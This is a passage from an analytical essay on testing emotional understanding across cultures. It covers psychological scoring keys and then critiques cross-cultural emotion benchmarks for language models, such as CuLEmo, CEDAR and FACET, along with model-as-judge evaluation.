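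Evidence from outside the test might settle the matter. With anchoring vignettes, everyone rates the same short descriptions of fictional people, and researchers use these ratings to correct for differences in how people use the scale. The correction works only if everyone understands the descriptions the same way. If an Arabic speaker and a Japanese speaker rate a woman's discomfort during the greeting kisses differently, they may be using the scale differently, or they may disagree about how she feels.

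Another check is whether scores predict an outcome that matters. Anastasi counts a test as fair if it predicts an outcome equally well for every group and doesn't consistently overestimate or underestimate how any group will do. But the outcome may share the test's bias. If a supervisor in Chicago judges a migrant's tact by Chicago norms, a test scored by the same norms could predict the supervisor's rating perfectly.

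Some researchers think that psychologists worry too much about invariance. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue that an item may work differently between groups for reasons that are part of what the test is meant to measure. Deleting it would then make the test less valid. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that strict standards for invariance came from concern about fairness in selecting individuals and can hide the differences that cross-cultural researchers study. It recommends checking whether countries' average scores are related to other facts about those countries as theory predicts.

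These are good reasons to keep a survey of thirty countries even if a few items work differently in different countries. They don't help an employer who is choosing between two candidates and needs to know that neither gained points by growing up with the test author's concepts. *The Mismeasure of Culture* itself accepts invariance testing for that purpose.

### A key for each community

With local scoring keys, nobody loses marks for following the norms they grew up with. But a local key may not be enough if the questions come from elsewhere. Questions about office rivalry would still be about offices even if the Hadza supplied the answers. Anastasi recommends indigenous tests for research on other cultures, with tasks based on the skills that matter in each culture.

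Scores from different scoring keys are hard to compare. Suppose a woman in Osaka gets 80 per cent on a Japanese test and a man in Cairo gets 80 per cent on an Egyptian one. They are equally skilled only if the tests are equally difficult. Researchers could compare the tests' difficulty by giving both to people who have lived in both cities. But someone who spent her childhood in Cairo and her working life in Osaka may know one place better, so a gap between her two scores could be due to her history rather than a difference in difficulty.

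The researchers could instead report ranks, saying that each person is in the top tenth locally. But a rank depends on how well the comparison group performs. Anastasi describes 72 adults who took both the 1955 and 1981 editions of a standard intelligence test. Their average IQ was 111.3 on the older edition and 103.8 on the newer one, which suggests that the later comparison group performed better. If that can happen within one country in 26 years, there is little reason to assume that the top tenth in Osaka and the top tenth in Cairo are equally skilled.

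Many uses of a test don't require comparing people from different cultures. A clinician in Osaka wants to know whether a patient is having difficulty by the standards of the people he lives with. According to Anastasi, explaining why someone scored as she did requires considering where she grew up, but a test of whether she is ready for a new country should reflect what that country will demand of her. The teacher who moved from Osaka to Chicago could therefore take a Chicago test to find out what she needs to learn, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of the skill she had in Osaka.

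A local key also assumes that the community agrees on an answer. Suppose that wedding guests tease a bride about her cooking. Most of the older guests say that she feels amused, and most of the young women say that she feels humiliated. If older people outnumber young women in the reference group, "amused" becomes the right answer. The test's author could write separate keys for the old and the young, but the young women will disagree among themselves too, and there is no obvious place to stop dividing the group short of one key per person. Asking elders, clergy or professors to decide would let the people with the most authority, who are seldom the ones being teased, say what everyone else feels.

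It might be better to ask how the guests' opinions differ. "What share of the older guests would say that the bride feels amused? What share of the young women?" A survey can supply the right answers, so nobody has to speak for the whole community. A guest who knows that the joke isn't equally funny to everyone would also get credit, which wouldn't happen if the majority's answer were the only correct one. The test's author still has to decide whom to survey, though, and a comparison of old and young may miss a sharper division between the bride's family and the groom's. The survey also can't show how this particular bride feels.

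### Learning unfamiliar norms

A test could instead measure how well people learn norms that none of them grew up with. In Mortillaro and Schlegel's format, people study one person's reactions and then predict new ones. A test could extend this format to an invented community.

Imagine an island where people take spoken thanks as a sign that a favour has become a debt. Thanking them hurts their feelings, while an unannounced visit the next day pleases them. The test has three parts. Test-takers first read 20 short scenes and predict whether an islander will be pleased or hurt, without learning whether they are right. They then make predictions for 40 more scenes and see after each one how the islander reacted. Finally, they predict reactions in 20 new scenes, again without feedback. The score is the share of the possible improvement that they achieve:

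learning score = (final correct − initial correct) ÷ (20 − initial correct)

Someone who goes from 10 correct answers to 16 has gained six of a possible ten and scores 0.6, the same as someone who goes from 15 to 18 and gains three of a possible five. The formula allows for the head start of a person whose relatives rarely thank one another. To reduce that advantage further, the author could write a second version in which thanks please the islanders and unannounced visits offend them, and give each version to half of the people from every country.

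The right answers follow from the rules invented for an imaginary community, not from the norms of a real one. Every answer key still adopts some community's norms, but this is a much weaker objection to the test's neutrality when the community is imaginary.

A more serious objection is that the test may have little to do with emotion. A person could learn the islanders' rule as a code, without understanding why thanks might hurt someone. Tomas, who learned to console bereaved colleagues by copying other people, might do very well. Adding a similar task that doesn't involve feelings, such as learning which goods the island's traders will accept, could show how much of the score is due to general skill at learning rules.

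The author could also include islanders who don't fit the pattern, such as a woman who worked abroad for years and, the scenes suggest, misses hearing "thank you". To predict her reaction, test-takers have to think about what thanks have come to mean to her. The invented rules no longer determine the answer, so the author has to judge what a person with her history would probably feel. That judgment draws on ideas about homesickness and gratitude from the author's own culture, and the answer key depends more on that culture as the test requires more understanding.

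The format may also favour some people. Gonthier describes teenagers in Ghana who came close to English scores on Raven's matrices only after spending a lot of time getting used to the test. Anastasi notes that cultures differ in how much they encourage people to apply a skill learned in one setting to another, and that Western-style schooling encourages it. A person who has always learned about others by living and working with them may do badly with 80 written scenes about imaginary islanders, but get on well with real islanders after a month among them. Practice sessions would help, as would using actors instead of written scenes.

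Even a perfect version of this test would not be neutral about what emotional competence is, because it rewards people who quickly learn to predict strangers' feelings. That skill matters more to a trader or a migrant than to someone who spends her life among the same families. A village midwife who has known her neighbour for thirty years may be able to tell from the way the neighbour shuts a door that the neighbour's marriage is in trouble. Yet she might learn the islanders' habits slowly and score below a travelling salesman who has never known anyone that well. Some communities may also distrust people who adjust easily to any company, although the test only requires people to predict the islanders' feelings, not to adopt their norms.

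People also differ in how much practice they get with other cultures. Members of a minority often have to learn the majority's habits to find work or stay out of trouble, while members of the majority can ignore the minority's habits. A high score may therefore partly reflect what someone has had to put up with. None of this matters much when choosing a nurse to work abroad, since the job requires the skill however she acquired it, but it would be the wrong test for choosing a village's next midwife.

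## Testing whether language models understand emotion across cultures

Language models are trained on text by people in many countries, so they might have learned the emotional norms of more than one community. To check this, some researchers have given models the tests that psychologists wrote for people. Others have built benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for comparing models, whose correct answers come from several countries or languages.

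### Models on tests written for people

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The researchers compared the models' average scores with those of the people who took the tests in the original validation studies.

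| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding | Say what someone feels | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Name two emotions in one episode | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Choose helpful thoughts about one's own situation | 86% | 56% |
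| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Respond to a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% |

Across all five tests, the models averaged 81 per cent and the people 56 per cent. Some of the questions have been online for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. That can't easily explain the whole result, because the models also did very well on the regulation test, whose copyrighted questions the researchers couldn't reprint.

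The regulation test may also be unfair to people because it asks which two of four thoughts they would have, so someone who admits to brooding loses marks for being honest. A model has no habit of brooding, so part of the 30-point gap on that test may reflect people's honesty rather than a difference in knowledge.

Researchers in Australia and Switzerland wrote the tests, and the scoring keys came from experts and from theories of emotion and conflict. In one question about regulating emotion, you have finished an important project and your boss complains that you neglected your other projects. You get credit for thinking about the client's praise. Thinking that you should have been better organised appears to count as self-blame, which the key treats as harmful. Chinese speakers who feel *can kui* often respond by trying to improve themselves, so some of them might consider that thought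 a sensible start.

A high score shows that a model can identify the answers these keys count as correct, more reliably than the mostly young, English-speaking people in the comparison groups. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that the same answers may be wrong in other cultures. The six models also mostly got the same questions right and wrong, so a user who doubts one chatbot's advice may not get an independent opinion from another.

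### The same questions in six countries

CuLEmo, the benchmark with the question about wearing black to a wedding, has a separate answer key for each of six countries. Belay and colleagues collected 400 situations in English, on subjects such as etiquette, religion, dress and family. They took ideas from the web, language models and people who knew each country. They used Google Translate to translate the situations into Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Spanish, and native speakers corrected the translations. At least five people in each country then chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral for each question. The majority choice became the correct answer, and two more people voted if there was no majority.

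The answer keys for even the two most similar pairs of countries matched on only 55 per cent of the questions, and those for Germany and India matched on 29 per cent.

Much of this variation comes from how often people reported feeling no particular emotion. "Neutral" was the right answer to 87 per cent of the German questions, 58 per cent of the Emirati ones and about half of the American ones. A program that always answered "neutral" would score 87 per cent for Germany, whereas the best model scored 72 per cent. Accuracy on this benchmark partly measures whether a model answers "neutral" about as often as people in a country do when asked about topics such as tipping or table manners.

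The researchers also varied the language of the prompt (the text given to the model) and whether the prompt named the country, as in "You live in Ethiopia". The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Country | English, country named | Local language, country named | English, no country | Local language, no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 54% | 29% | 48% | 27% |
| Germany | 51% | 50% | 46% | 45% |
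| India | 40% | 40% | 37% | 41% |
| Mexico | 64% | 65% | 63% | 64% |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 48% | 55% | 46% |

Asking the questions in English improved GPT-4's scores most for Ethiopia and somewhat for the United Arab Emirates, but made almost no difference for the other three countries. Belay and colleagues attribute such gaps to how much text in each language the models were trained on and how well they learned to follow instructions in it. Ministral-8B, a small model, scored 61 per cent on the Emirati questions in English and 6 per cent in Arabic. Random guessing among six answers would score about 17 per cent, so the Arabic score probably reflects trouble with the task itself more than a lack of knowledge about life in the Emirates.

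Naming the country helped less than the researchers suggest. They report that it raised GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi by 21 points, but their own results for that task are 40 per cent with the country named and 41 per cent without. In English, naming the country added at most six points to GPT-4's scores, so it would have scored most of its 54 per cent for Ethiopia without any mention of Ethiopia.

Individual answers show the same lack of adjustment. When asked how it would feel if its parents arranged a marriage without consulting it, GPT-4 chose anger for all six countries. Most people in the United States and the Emirates also chose anger, but most in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico chose neutral. An earlier study, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023), found that models such as ChatGPT reflected Western norms of emotion even when they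 replied in other languages.

### Scenes that divide seven languages

CEDAR, which includes the scene with the greeting kisses, is larger and was meant to be harder. Dai and colleagues used a language model to turn descriptions of customs and social situations from existing collections into about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about how somebody feels. Another model rewrote the stories to address the reader as "you" and removed phrases that revealed the emotion.

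Three models then predicted how speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili would answer. The researchers dropped a story if the models gave three different answers within a language, or if their majority answer was the same in every language. They then chose, from the remaining 7,000 or so, the stories whose predicted answers differed most in valence and arousal. The final set has 1,166 scenes in words and 400 with pictures, each in seven languages, for a total of 10,962 items.

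At least five native speakers labelled each item with one of fourteen emotions, and the majority label again counted as the right answer. The researchers tested 17 models, two of them only on the scenes described in words. The table gives the results on those scenes for three well-known models. The last row, calculated from the published label counts, shows the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer in each language.

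| | Arabic | Chinese | English | Hindi | Japanese | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 43% | 58% | 51% | 36% | 53% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 40% | 54% | 47% | 43% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 48% | 62% | 44% | 30% | 34% | 38% |
| Most common answer | 22% | 21% | 23% | 17% | 28% | 22% | 18% |

Gemini had the highest average of the 17 models, at 47 per cent, and also did best on the scenes with pictures, at 41 per cent. Dai and colleagues conclude that models know Western emotional norms better than others. The English results fit that conclusion, but the results in other languages fit it less well. GPT-4o did better in Swahili than in Spanish, and Claude did much better in Arabic than in Spanish.

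In Japanese, Claude scored only slightly higher than a program that always answered "embarrassment". Across the seven languages combined, all 17 models chose embarrassment less often than a majority of native speakers did. This lowers a model's score most in Japanese, where embarrassment was the right answer for 326 of the 1,166 scenes.

Dai and colleagues also tested prompts written in a different language from the item. On Japanese items with pictures, the model Gemma 3 27B scored 30.46 per cent with Japanese prompts, 39.30 per cent with Arabic ones and 44.14 per cent with English ones. They suggest that a Japanese prompt may bring out stereotypes about Japan, and that the model may rely on English for its reasoning.

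A simpler possible explanation is that changing the prompt's language also changes the answer choices, because the prompt contains the list of emotion words. The Japanese list has *hazukashisa* where the English one has "embarrassment", and its word for "amusement" can also mean looking forward to something. The model may match the English words to the scenes more accurately without having a better understanding of Japanese feelings. An experiment that kept the Japanese emotion words and translated only the instructions could distinguish between these explanations.

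### What CEDAR takes for granted

Every scene passed through English, including those from Arabic and Japanese collections, which were translated into English and then back again. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations 9.2 out of 10 for keeping the details of the English version, but a well-translated scene can still make little sense to the person answering. In one scene, a host shows you how to eat with your right hand and asks you to try, and the question is how you feel eating with your hands for the first time. Many Hindi speakers have eaten that way since childhood, so they have to answer for an imaginary person who hasn't.

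The greeting scene has a similar problem. Cheek-kissing is an ordinary family custom for some of the Arabic speakers who labelled the scene but foreign to most of the Japanese speakers. The Japanese speakers' embarrassment may reflect the unfamiliar custom more than how people in Japan feel when relatives greet each other. Other scenes divide people for clearer reasons. In one, you enjoy a meal containing pork, and Arabic speakers chose disgust while the others chose contentment.

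The fourteen emotions come from research published in English, and the list has no "neutral". In CuLEmo, most Germans chose "neutral" for most questions. CEDAR participants who felt little had to choose an emotion anyway, and some may have settled on contentment, the mildest pleasant word on the list and the most common label overall. The translated labels don't always match either. Like *hazukashisa*, Spanish *vergüenza* includes shame as well as embarrassment.

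Using language models to select the scenes creates a more serious blind spot. If the models gave the same answer in all seven languages, the researchers discarded the scene before any native speaker saw it. Some of those scenes do produce the same feeling everywhere, but others may divide people in ways the models didn't predict. CEDAR therefore leaves out the cases in which models are most likely to overlook a cultural difference. Two of the three models used for selection, Claude and Gemini, were also among the 17 tested, and the researchers had already removed the scenes on which the three disagreed.

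The selection also means that 47 per cent isn't an estimate of how often Gemini understands people in ordinary conversation, because people often talk about events, such as bereavements and exam results, that nearly everyone feels the same way about.

Finally, at least one labeller disagreed with the majority answer on 6,477 of the 8,162 items in words, or 79 per cent. If five people labelled each item and never more than one dissented, the majority answer would get 84 per cent of the votes on average. The true figure is probably lower, since many votes must have been closer than four to one. A native speaker would therefore also score well below 100 per cent.

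Dai and colleagues used a more lenient method that accepted the two most popular answers. They scored four models with F1, which combines how many of a label's cases a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. GPT-4o scored 0.76 out of 1 in English, but 0.59 in Japanese and 0.58 in Chinese. Strict marking therefore can't be the only reason models do better in English.

### Whose emotion, and who is judging

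When a Zambian reads about a Swiss student's shame, two cultures are involved. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) distinguishes the generator, who had the emotion, from the interpreter, who judges it. CuLEmo and CEDAR can't separate these roles because the people answering report how they themselves would feel.

Turdubaeva and Lee used a survey from the 1990s in which students described events that had made them feel joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. They took 50 events for each emotion from each of 15 countries. They gave every event, in English, to six models 15 times. In each prompt, they told the model it was a person from one of the 15 countries and asked which emotion it would feel. They counted an answer as right if it matched the emotion the student had reported.

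GPT-4o's accuracy depended much more on which country an event came from than on which nationality the model was role-playing. Average accuracy ranged from 62 per cent for events from China to 80 per cent for those from Austria and Malawi, but only from 72 to 75 per cent across the nationalities it role-played.

Models sometimes did better when they answered as someone from the country the events came from. GPT-4o was right about 67 per cent of Chinese events when it answered as a Chinese person, compared with 62 per cent on average. But the average over the 15 pairs in which the countries matched was 74 per cent, the same as the average over all 225 combinations.

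Western bias doesn't explain the differences between generators well. GPT-4o did better on events from India, Honduras and Malawi than on those from the United States. It scored 69 per cent on events from both Sweden and Zambia, but 80 per cent on those from Malawi, which borders Zambia. Some students may instead have written shorter or vaguer descriptions, or had worse translators.

The study provides less evidence about interpreters, because all of them were the same model under different instructions and no Zambian or Indian read the events. The scoring can also penalize a model for following its instructions. Suppose an Austrian student felt guilty about leaving a family dinner early, but most Indians in that position would feel ashamed. A model told to answer as an Indian follows the prompt if it answers "shame", but is marked wrong. A better experiment would have people from each country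 judge the same events, and ask them separately what the writer felt and what they themselves would have felt.

The models recognised joy very well and disgust poorly, often confused guilt with shame, and answered "sadness" for many events that had caused anger, disgust or shame. The events themselves may partly explain these mistakes, since a student who failed an exam could reasonably report any of several unpleasant emotions.

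### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. More recently, *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models looked at works of art and predicted which of eight emotions, or "other", most speakers of English, Chinese or Arabic would feel.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
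| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 51% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 42% | 32% |

Gemini had the best overall average of the 16, at just under 50 per cent. These scores aren't comparable with CEDAR's, because reacting to a painting is a different task from reacting to a family visit. But they show that English still had an advantage in mid-2026. The results don't cover the stronger models released since then.

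The language of the prompt mattered here too, though not consistently. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, predicted Chinese speakers' answers correctly 39 per cent of the time with Chinese prompts and 50 per cent with English ones. It predicted Arabic speakers' answers correctly 38 per cent of the time with both Arabic and English prompts.

More training on examples from the benchmark raised the same model's accuracy for Chinese speakers from 39 to 77 per cent, so its low score was due to something it could learn, though it is less clear what. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the model notes on what things in a picture, such as a full moon, tend to make people in each culture feel. Relevant notes raised its accuracy for Chinese speakers by 25 points, but randomly chosen notes raised it by 16. About two thirds of the improvement from relevant notes may therefore have come from learning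 which answers are popular in the benchmark rather than what things like the moon mean to people, much as Tomas learned the usual condolences without understanding grief.

The benchmark also uses language as a proxy for culture. About three quarters of the Arabic speakers who labelled the newly added works lived in Egypt, and about 70 per cent of the English speakers lived in the United Kingdom. A model could therefore score well against the Arabic labels and still misjudge a Moroccan's emotions.

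### Three ways to compare communities fairly

Reports on these benchmarks usually treat a model as fair if it is equally accurate for every community. That standard doesn't account for how much the members of each community agree. As with local keys, communities with more agreement have an advantage because their majority answers are easier to guess.

One alternative is to divide the model's accuracy by the rate at which native speakers give the majority answer. Another is to test whether the model is equally useful to people in each community, for instance by measuring how often it recognises what an individual user feels.

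The three standards can conflict. Suppose that in community P, 90 per cent of people give the majority answer to each question, and in community Q only 60 per cent do. A model finds the majority answer 72 per cent of the time for P and 54 per cent for Q. Assume for simplicity that when it misses the majority answer, it gives one that nobody chose. Its answer then matches a randomly chosen user's feeling with these probabilities:

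P: 0.72 × 0.90 = 0.648

Q: 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.324

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority answer | 72% | 54% |
| Accuracy divided by native speakers' rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance of matching a user's own feeling | 65% | 32% |

The model is less accurate on Q than on P, although it does better on Q relative to native speakers. A user in Q is still only half as likely as a user in P to find that the model has understood them.

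Adjusting for agreement can also widen a gap. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the majority answer received 71 per cent of English speakers' votes, 76 per cent of Chinese speakers' and 70 per cent of Arabic speakers'. Dividing Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy by these shares gives 0.84 for English, 0.67 for Chinese and 0.56 for Arabic. The gap between English and Chinese looks larger after the adjustment because Chinese speakers agreed more and the model still did worse. These ratios are rough because the benchmark includes only works on which each language group had a majority, which overstates how much people agree about art in general.

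The adjusted score helps a developer who wants to know what a model still has to learn about a community, because it doesn't penalise the model for disagreement among the community's members. It is a poor guide to whether the model is ready for use there. A model that always gave the majority answer would get full marks for both P and Q, but it would misread 10 per cent of users in P and 40 per cent in Q. Learning more about Q's norms couldn't reduce that 40 per cent, because the model would have to take account of what each user said, or ask them.

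Mistakes may also harm some users more than others. When a chatbot misunderstands them, some users will say so, but a user who was brought up not to contradict a helper may thank it and close the window, and the developer's records will count her as satisfied.

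## Testing how language models express emotion and respond to what is left unsaid

A chatbot can name the right emotion and still reply badly. For example, a woman might write that she cooked a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary and her husband came home at ten without a gift, although he had reminded a colleague about a wife's birthday the week before. A model might correctly choose "disappointment" from a list and then send her a numbered plan for better communication. Benchmarks such as CuLEmo and CEDAR would mark its answer correct because they test only the choice of label.

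### Naming a feeling and replying to it

The anniversary dinner comes from FACET, the benchmark used in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. FACET tests both skills with 480 items, each in Chinese and English. In the 300 items with an answer key, the model names an openly expressed emotion, names a hidden one, predicts how somebody will feel, chooses the best response to an awkward social situation, or rates how serious a suicide risk is. In the other 180, it writes a reply to someone who is upset.

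A message has no single right reply, so a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged which of two models' replies to the same message was better. From many such comparisons, the researchers calculated ratings like those used in chess, where beating a strong opponent counts for more. The table shows four of the nine models tested.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Reply rating, Chinese | Reply rating, English |
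|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 54% | 825 | 949 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 57% | 1,088 | 1,041 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54% | 50% | 1,252 | 1,080 |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 47% | 1,214 | 1,263 |

GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both languages, but its replies had the lowest rating of the nine models in Chinese and the second lowest in English. It briefly acknowledged the feelings of the woman who had cooked the dinner, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. Doubao pointed out that her husband could remember a colleague's occasion but had forgotten hers.

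The average ratings hide some of GPT-5's strengths. In English, it came second at helping people cope with their feelings but last at matching their tone and sounding natural. The judge also had instructions to mark down English replies over 300 words, so GPT-5 may have lost some comparisons because of length.

A model can therefore be good at recognising emotions and poor at responding to them, but it's unclear how the two skills are related in general. In the published averages, accuracy and reply rating have a correlation of −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. With only nine models, the true correlation for Chinese could plausibly be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.50. Leaving out GPT-5 changes the Chinese estimate to 0.07.

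### Hidden emotions in Chinese and English

In one of FACET's hidden-emotion items, Mary discovers that her husband deleted his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He says he was only clearing his phone's memory. She answers that he and his ex chat so happily that perhaps she should keep out of the way. The model has to choose the hidden emotion from a list of 62, and the answer key gives dissatisfaction and anger.

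GPT-5 scored 57.60 per cent on these items in Chinese and 31.94 per cent in English. No model scored more than 38.33 per cent in English. The models may miss subtext in English, or the answer key may reflect how Chinese speakers would interpret the scenes, so that reasonable English answers count as wrong.

The way the researchers built the test makes the second explanation plausible. Psychologists designed templates, and a language model drafted items that the psychologists then rewrote. Another model used 228 of the rewritten items as examples to produce more than 800 candidates, which the psychologists filtered and revised. They took the emotion labels from Western lists but kept only those relevant to emotional expression in Chinese.

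The researchers checked the translations by back-translation, translating the text back into its original language and comparing the two versions. This can reveal lost details, but it doesn't show whether an English speaker would infer the same feeling. In the English version, Mary ends by asking, "do you want me to avoid it?", which few native speakers would say. The paper reports no separate English key and no scores from English-speaking people.

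The other tasks help to distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows the average accuracy of the nine models on each task.

| Task | Chinese | English | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an openly expressed emotion | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Name a hidden emotion | 47% | 29% | 18 |
| Predict an emotion | 48% | 43% | 5 |
| Choose a response to a social situation | 64% | 64% | 0 |
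| Rate a suicide risk | 57% | 54% | 2 |

The gaps are largest in the first three tasks, which are the only ones that use the list of emotions. When the models had to choose a response or a level of risk, they did about as well in English as in Chinese. This is evidence against a general weakness in English and suggests that the labels, or the judgements behind them, don't transfer well.

But a problem with the labels alone wouldn't explain why the gap is twice as large for hidden emotions as for open ones. The models may really be worse at subtext in English, or the hints may have lost some of their meaning in translation. A Chinese reader may hear anger in a wife's offer to keep out of the way, while an English reader hears hurt. Giving the English items to English speakers would help settle this. If most of them agreed with the answer key, the models would be missing the subtext, but if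 they also scored around 30 per cent, the key would be wrong for English.

The Chinese results alone are better evidence that models have trouble with subtext. Models scored 13 points lower on hidden emotions than on open ones, and translation into English can't explain that gap, although people might find the hidden items harder too. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models chose "grievance", which the researchers interpret as passive hurt, but the correct answer in the key is aversion or dissatisfaction. A person whose work has been belittled could easily feel both hurt and dissatisfied.

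The researchers also report that a model's gap between languages on hidden emotions correlates at 0.80 with its total gap on the tasks with an answer key. They take this as a sign that subtext is especially sensitive to culture. But the total includes the hidden-emotion gap, so some correlation is inevitable. If the gaps on the five tasks were unrelated and varied equally, each would still correlate with the total at about 0.45. With nine models, the plausible range for the reported correlation is about 0.3 to 0.96.

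The paper infers from the theory of constructed emotion that "emotional competence cannot be assessed in a culturally neutral manner". That is a reason to give English its own answer key, or at least not to treat GPT-5's score of 31.94 per cent as a measure of how well it understands English speakers.

### Playing an American, a Mexican or a Chilean

Another way to test models is to ask what emotions a person from a particular country would show. Psychologists call emotions that bind people together, such as closeness and guilt, socially engaging, and those that assert the self, such as pride and anger, socially disengaging. *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues, 2024) compared how strongly people in Chile, Mexico and the United States express both kinds.

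The study asked 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans to imagine telling friends and family about a success, a failure, or good or bad news concerning someone close to them. For each situation, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of twelve emotions. Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse.

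Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, gave the same questions to six models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told each model to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean, and asked every question 190 times. All six models rated engaging emotions higher than disengaging ones, even when answering as white Americans. In a second experiment, the models had to choose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion. Five of the six still favoured engaging emotions when answering as white Americans, though two did so only about 55 per cent of the time.

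The result depends on which emotions count as engaging, and the paper is inconsistent about this. A table lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, but the text reverses them. Salvador and colleagues class guilt and shame as engaging. So does the textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, which also classes anger and frustration as disengaging.

The mistake would matter a good deal if it had affected the analysis. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that European Americans expressed positive engaging emotions, such as closeness, more than positive disengaging ones, such as pride. Their overall preference for disengaging emotions must therefore come from the four negative emotions, two of which the table misplaces. But the error is probably only in the table, because the researchers treat guilt as engaging when they discuss individual models. They also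 found that most models exaggerated closeness and friendliness over pride and self-esteem more for European Americans than for Latin Americans, the opposite of the human pattern. The mistake would not change that finding, which involves only positive emotions.

The researchers suggest this may happen because developers train chatbots to be warm and agreeable, and the warmth carries over into role-play. But models don't necessarily favour close relationships in everything they write. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on dilemmas such as arranged marriage, for users in ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than local survey answers would predict, and the gap was largest for Nigeria. A model may therefore emphasise closeness when it plays an American and independence when it advises a Nigerian.

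The models' answers also varied too little. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured variety by the effective number of points in use on the six-point scale:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers at each point, and the sum covers all the points in use. A group that used all six points equally would score 6, and one that always gave the same answer would score 1. The European Americans scored 4.9, while the models playing them averaged 2.8. When the imaginary American had failed a test, every model gave all the positive emotions the same rating every time.

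This is a good reason not to use models in place of survey participants, but the comparison is a little unfair. The 198 Americans had different ages, families and temperaments, while each model received the same short description 190 times. If one person answered the same question 190 times, the answers might vary very little.

Most of the original comparisons also varied language along with culture, because the models answered in English as Americans and in Spanish as Latin Americans. When the researchers used English for everyone, all six models came closer to the human results. The researchers infer that models draw on more knowledge of Latin American culture in English than in Spanish. But much of the improvement was in comparisons between Latin Americans and European Americans, so it may have occurred because the models use a rating scale differently in the two languages, and using only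 English removed that difference.

### When a model is the judge

Ratings of replies in FACET depend on the judge's standards. The researchers compared seven models' judgements with those of three psychologists on 75 questions. They measured agreement with kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall, GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists slightly more than Gemini did, but Gemini was more consistent across the five skills. Even so, Gemini's kappa for how natural a reply sounded was only 0.57.

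Gemini also judged its own replies against those of the other models. The researchers hid the models' names, but a judge may still favor replies in a style like its own. Any such bias wasn't enough to put Gemini first, since it ranked third in Chinese and seventh in English.

Agreement with three psychologists doesn't show that ordinary users in different countries would approve of the same replies. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) examined this kind of problem for six harmful behaviours, such as stereotyping and encouraging delusions. Its 60 participants, five from each of 12 countries, each read 31 short texts and said whether the AI in them had shown a particular behaviour fully, partly or not at all.

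In one text, a user suspects that a visitor caused an illness through *usog*, a Filipino folk belief. The AI rejects this explanation and names medical causes, but agrees to record the visit alongside the symptoms for a doctor. Readers had to decide whether the AI endorsed the belief by agreeing to record the visit. Majorities in all 12 countries gave the same answer to only one of the 11 such questions of judgement in the texts.

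Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose as their judge, matched the local majority 68 per cent of the time. Model judges' verdicts also varied less between countries than people's did. Ayad and colleagues conclude that these judges tend to default to a single typical view. A developer who relied on one could wrongly believe that a model behaves acceptably everywhere, because the judge applies the same standard to every country.

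The study probably overstates how well it can separate one country's standards from another's. Each country had its own texts, which a language model had adapted to local life, so a stricter verdict in Pakistan than in Germany could be due to differences between the texts. Five people are also too few to represent a country. Agreement within countries, measured with a version of kappa, ranged from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France, so another five French participants might well have produced different majorities.

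The participants read only English, and the researchers left empathy and politeness for future work, so their results can't show how much FACET's ratings would change with other judges. To find out, researchers could ask Chinese and English speakers to compare the same pairs of replies without telling them which reply Gemini preferred.

The problem extends beyond ratings of empathy. Jeripity Venkata used two model judges to score how individualist each piece of advice was, and their scores correlated at only 0.575. Averaging the two reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that both judges share.

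### Answering what a user hasn't said

Suppose a widower asks a chatbot how long soup keeps in the fridge. He adds that his son used to come on Sundays and that he always makes too much. He may only want to know about the soup, but he may also be lonely.

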